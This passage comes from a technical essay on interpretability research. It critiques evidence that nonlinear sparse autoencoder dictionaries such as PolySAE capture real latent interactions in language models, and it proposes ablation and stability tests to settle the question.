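Koromilas and colleagues first tested whether the product terms merely reflect which latents tend to appear together. They ran their TopK dictionaries for GPT-2 Small on a million web texts. For each pair of latents, they compared the strength of the interaction in the decoder's weights with the number of tokens on which both latents were active. The correlation was 0.06. An ordinary SAE has no interaction weights, so for comparison they used the covariance of its latents' activations, which correlated with co-occurrence at 0.82.

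The low correlation is good evidence that the decoder doesn't simply give frequent pairs strong interactions. The contrast with the 0.82 correlation for covariance adds less evidence than it seems to. Covariance is calculated from the same activations as the co-occurrence counts and tends to be larger for pairs that are often active together, so a high correlation is expected. Interaction strength is calculated from the weights alone, and a decoder with random weights would presumably also show a correlation near zero. Comparing PolySAE with an untrained copy of itself, or calculating the covariance of PolySAE's own latents, would be more informative.

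Koromilas and colleagues are especially interested in pairs that interact strongly but rarely occur together, which they say are often meaningful. Training constrains these pairs least. If two latents are never active on the same token, their product is always zero, so no training example directly constrains their interaction vector. The vector is then determined by the 64 shared channels, which were fitted to other pairs.

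### Do the pairs make sense?

Koromilas and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to estimate how many interactions people could interpret. For each pair of latents, they gave the model the tokens that most strongly activate each latent, along with sentences in which both were active. The model scored each sentence from 0 to 1 for how well it matched the composite concept. Of the 70,000 pairs, 8,550 (about 12%) scored above 0.9. The researchers conclude that the quadratic terms add at least 8,550 compositional concepts to the dictionary.

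However, the prompt contained nothing about the interaction vector. A high score shows that two readable latents are active in a sentence that fits both, which could be just as true of a pair with zero interaction. The paper doesn't report ratings for weakly interacting pairs or for pairs from an ordinary SAE, either of which would show how much of the 12% is due to the decoder. For triples, it gives only selected examples, such as "supply", "line" and "road" for supply lines into Afghanistan.

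Some of the examples could also be explained by the decoder correcting the encoder's mistakes. In one, a latent for "diet" and "fitness" and another for "train" and "rail" are both active on the word "train" in "weight train". The second latent appears to represent the wrong sense of the word. If it adds something about railways to the reconstruction, the decoder could use the product of the two latents to cancel it. The network might then contain no step that corresponds to the interaction.

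### Steering with the sum of two directions

The steering experiment comes closest to a causal test. Koromilas and colleagues chose 27 compound concepts from their examples and wrote 12 neutral prompts for each, which gives 324 combinations of prompt and concept. While GPT-2 Small generated 50 tokens, they added the vector

α(d_i + d_j)

to the residual stream at layer 8, where d_i and d_j are the decoder directions of the two latents. They then looked at how highly the model ranked the target word as its next token.

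PolySAE's directions improved the rank over no steering in 230 of the 324 cases and worsened it in only 3. They did better than the ordinary SAE's directions for 21 of the 27 concepts, by an average of 41.5 places. In one example, the prompt had to be completed with the name of a controversial cross-border pipeline. With the directions for "Canada" and "oil", GPT-2 continued with "Keystone XL" under PolySAE and "Trans Mountain pipeline" under the ordinary SAE. Without steering, it named the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement. In a less clear example, the target was "Iron", for an enemy faction in a game, and the steered model wrote "Grim Reaper".

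This experiment shows that PolySAE's individual latents have useful directions. The paper presents it as evidence that the learned interaction directions steer the model, but d_i and d_j are the first-order directions, and their sum leaves out the product term, so the experiment does not test the interaction vector. The result also raises doubt about whether that vector is needed. If a plain sum of "Canada" and "oil" at layer 8 leads the model to "Keystone", the later layers can apparently form the compound from its parts without a third direction at that point.

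A second measurement has the same limitation. Koromilas and colleagues estimated a direction for each concept by averaging activations over 20 sentences that contain it and subtracting the average over 20 that don't. The sum of the two PolySAE directions had a mean cosine similarity of 0.372 with this estimate, compared with 0.311 for the ordinary SAE. PolySAE was closer for 11 concepts, the ordinary SAE was closer for 2, and the other 14 were ties. The researchers took the concepts from pairs they had found in PolySAE, so the ordinary SAE may also have lacked equally suitable latents for some of them.

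### Adding a nonlinear component to an SAE

In *Feature Integration Spaces*, Claflin (2026; preprint 2025) hypothesizes that networks use the same activations to store which concepts are present and how they combine. To capture how concepts combine, Claflin predicts an SAE's reconstruction error from the SAE's own latents. The predictor has a linear part and a part that multiplies latents in 300 shared channels, much like PolySAE's quadratic term. A small network then processes the products, so the multiplicative part can also contain higher-order interactions.

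The experiments used layer 16 of OpenLLaMA-3B and a dictionary of 50,000 latents. Adding the predictor to a finished SAE, restricted to its 250 most active latents, reduced the reconstruction error by 23%. Training the two together reduced it by 41%, from 0.275 to 0.162. Joint training also reduced the disturbance to the model's output probabilities, measured by KL divergence, by about 52%.

Hardly any of this gain requires interactions. The linear part alone reduced the KL divergence by 50.9%, and adding the nonlinear part raised the reduction to 51.9%. The nonlinear part alone reduced the divergence by 8.6%, which is the basis for the paper's statement that 3% of the parameters deliver 16.5% of the improvement. As with interacting latents, the credit depends on the order, since the nonlinear part contributes 8.6 percentage points if added first and 1 point if added second. Claflin acknowledges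 that the two gains largely overlap.

The large linear gain is puzzling, because the linear part is another weighted sum of latents. If it takes the same code as the SAE's decoder, the two together are equivalent to a single linear decoder. The gain might come from training instead, especially since joint training used only 5 million tokens, compared with 300 million or more for PolySAE. The baseline also varies within the paper. An SAE described earlier has an error of 0.136, lower than the joint model's 0.162, though the settings may not be comparable. Training a second SAE directly on the residuals, as a control, apparently gave no significant gain.

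Claflin also tested whether the nonlinear part affects behaviour. A second SAE, trained on the 300 channels, produced 7,500 "integration features". The test sentences were formal or informal and emotional or neutral, in a 2×2 factorial design, and feature 4022 responded most distinctly to the four conditions. Claflin then fixed this feature at several multiples of its normal value and measured how the logits of twelve words changed. There were three words for each condition, such as "perhaps, therefore, consequently" for formal, neutral language. The effect on the informal, emotional words was in the opposite direction to the effect on the other groups, and the interaction between formality and emotion was statistically significant (p = 0.027).

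This is an interaction between groups of output words, which doesn't require any latents to interact. A single fixed vector that favours "totally, literally, absolutely" over the other nine words would produce the same pattern in a linear model. To show that the latents for emotion and formality interact, one would have to switch each on and off in all four combinations and measure a single output.

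The controls support a narrower conclusion. No such interaction appeared after changing the linear part or feature 1113, which was active on the stimuli but did not differ between the four conditions. But the positive result comes from only one feature out of 7,500 and twelve words, and the paper doesn't give the number of stimulus sentences or training runs. Claflin also found that the text that most activates the integration features is mostly words like "that" or closing brackets, so it is unclear what these features mean.

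### How much freedom should the decoder have?

A more general objection applies to every nonlinear dictionary. *The non-linear representation dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) argues that unrestricted nonlinear maps between a network's activations and an algorithm's variables can align almost any network with almost any algorithm. If such a map always exists, finding one is not evidence about the network.

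In an extreme case, a dictionary could have a single latent that takes a different value for every activation in the training data, and a decoder that is a lookup table returning the stored activation for each value. It would reconstruct those activations perfectly from a code that could hardly be sparser, but we would learn nothing from it about how the network works.

Freedom in choosing the readout is also a problem. In the running example, r = z_1 + z_2 + 1.5 z_1 z_2, which one can rewrite as

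1 + 1.5r = (1 + 1.5z_1)(1 + 1.5z_2)

At the code (2, 1), this is 10 = 4 × 2.5. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so "star" and "coffee" don't interact if we measure log(1 + 1.5r) instead of r. The network's structure gives us some reason to prefer r, because later layers read the residual stream through linear maps, apart from normalisation.

One reply to the objection is to keep the decoder's degree low. A cubic polynomial with a limited number of coefficients cannot act as a lookup table for millions of activations. Dooms and colleagues also warn that unlimited expressive power leads to trivial solutions. They favour polynomials partly because they can measure a polynomial's complexity from its coefficients, without any data.

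A low rank restricts the decoder further. On GPT-2 Small, the only weights PolySAE uses solely for quadratic terms are the 49,152 entries of C₂, which serve 134 million pairs. If thousands of pairs not used to fit those weights had the right interaction vectors, chance would be an unlikely explanation. Koromilas and colleagues found that ranks above 64 did not improve reconstruction, and took this as a sign that interactions are low-dimensional. But PolySAE generally reconstructs no better than an ordinary SAE, so the result may only mean that product terms of any rank contribute little to reconstruction.

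These restrictions make a dictionary easier to test but don't show that its interactions correspond to interactions in the model. Showing this requires a comparison that could count against them, such as with a linear dictionary that has the same number of parameters, or with a PolySAE trained on a network with random weights. If the interactions from the random network looked just as strong and readable, those from the trained network would have more to do with the text and the dictionary than with anything the network had learned.

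### Would another dictionary contain the same latents?

A circuit whose nodes change with every training run is hard to treat as a description of the network. Dooms and colleagues compared bilinear autoencoders that differed only in the strength of their sparsity penalty. They matched each latent in one dictionary with a latent in the other, and also compared the spaces that the two dictionaries span. Individual latents agreed by only 15 to 50%, while the spaces agreed by more than 90% when the penalties were similar. Across different kinds of bilinear autoencoder, the latents agreed even less, but the spaces remained highly similar. They didn't vary the random seed alone, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement comes from the penalty.

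Two dictionaries that span the same space can give very different attribution scores. In the earlier bilinear decoder example, with w = (1, 3) and x = (2, 1), the dictionary used the coordinate axes, and its three latents contributed 4, 9 and 12 to the squared readout of 25. If the dictionary instead uses the axes (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, the contributions become 36, 1 and −12. Both dictionaries reconstruct xxᵀ perfectly and the total is still 25, but one latent now seems to suppress the output.

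Dooms and colleagues suggest that if several decompositions capture the same structure, we should ask which is most interpretable instead of which is true. Interpretability may be enough for exploring a model. But a circuit is a claim about which components produce an output, so someone who prefers one decomposition still has to show that its latents predict the effects of interventions. Dooms and colleagues have not yet tested this.

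### When is a nonlinear dictionary recoverable in principle?

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Dictionary Learning*, ask what one can recover if observations X come from latents Z through an unknown nonlinear function, X = g(Z). In general, many different choices of g and Z produce the same data. The paper nevertheless proves that some of the structure is the same in all of them, under these conditions:

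- The function g is smooth, and different latents always produce different observations.
- The latents can take any combination of real values, with positive probability density everywhere.
- The derivatives of each observed variable vary enough from one input to another, which the paper calls sufficient nonlinearity.
- During estimation, a penalty keeps the number of dependencies between latents and observed variables no larger than it is in the true process.

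The result concerns groups of latents. For any two sets of observed variables, the latents that influence both sets don't mix with those that influence only one, and the latents exclusive to one set don't mix with those exclusive to the other. One can also recover which latents influence which variables, up to relabelling. To identify every latent individually, the pattern of influence must be varied enough to single each one out, a condition Zheng and colleagues call sufficient diversity. The pattern doesn't have to be sparse.

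The third condition favours nonlinear decoders, because a linear function has constant derivatives and so fails it whenever an observed variable depends on more than one latent. But sparse dictionaries violate the other assumptions. A latent that is exactly zero on most inputs does not have positive density everywhere, and no smooth, invertible function can map 16,384 freely varying latents to 768 dimensions. A typical decoder direction also has nonzero entries in all 768 coordinates, so every coordinate depends on every latent and the comparison of sets can't separate the latents.

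Even full recovery would determine each latent only up to an invertible change of scale. If that change maps zero to zero, the interaction term computed from the four reconstructions stays the same, but integrated-gradients scores can shift, as they did when the dictionary stored a square root. The theorem is also about the process that generates the data, so applying it to activations could identify the factors behind their variation without showing which steps the network takes.

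The experiments are much smaller in scale than those on language models. In simulations, individual latents could be recovered accurately only from sufficiently diverse datasets. On images with known factors such as colour and shape, penalising dependencies usually worked better than penalising the latents themselves. With FactorVAE, for instance, the dependency penalty raised one measure of how well latents separate the factors of the Shapes3D dataset from 0.484 to 0.575, while the penalty on latents lowered it to 0.477. Zheng and colleagues leave large pretrained models to future work.

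### Tests for a latent-level circuit

None of this evidence settles whether PolySAE's interactions exist in the model, but fairly simple experiments could. The most direct is a factorial ablation before the dictionary. Using the input text or an earlier layer, a researcher switches "star" and "coffee" off separately and together, lets the network compute the activation x in all four cases, and calculates

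x(both) − x(star only) − x(coffee only) + x(neither)

If the decoder's interaction corresponds to a step in the network, this vector should have about the same direction and length as the interaction vector in the dictionary. Most pairs will show some interaction because the layers in between are nonlinear, so the researcher also needs results for pairs with negligible interaction strength. The test proposed earlier, which separates the decoder's interactions from those of later layers, can't replace this one because it only covers what happens after the dictionary.

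A second experiment would remove only the interaction vector. On a text about Starbucks, this means subtracting the product term and leaving the first-order terms for "star" and "coffee" in place. Words that fit Starbucks in particular should then become less likely, while words that fit coffee in general should change less. A good control is a random combination of the columns of C₂, scaled to the length of the interaction vector, since all of PolySAE's quadratic interaction vectors are combinations of those columns. Koromilas and colleagues could also repeat their steering experiment on the same 324 combinations, using the interaction vector instead of d_i + d_j.

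The interactions should also be stable across random seeds. This is harder to achieve for pairs than for single latents, because both members need a counterpart in the other dictionary. If half of the latents had one, and matches were independent, only a quarter of the pairs and an eighth of the triples could be compared. The researcher would then need to check whether the matched pairs have similar interaction vectors. Even if individual pairs are unstable, the space spanned by the interaction vectors may be stable, as with the bilinear autoencoders.

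Finally, the same tests should be run on a linear dictionary with as many parameters as PolySAE. On GPT-2 Small, PolySAE has about 688,000 more parameters than the ordinary SAE, enough for 448 additional latents. Training also took 108 minutes instead of 90, so the linear dictionary should be trained for longer too. The extra latents would probably not eliminate PolySAE's advantage in probing, because it did better across dictionaries of roughly 2,000 to 16,000 latents. But several hundred of them could each represent one compound. If a latent for "Starbucks" predicts the effect of removing "star" at an earlier layer as well as the product does, the linear description is preferable for circuit tracing, because its edges are easier to calculate and the compound has its own node.
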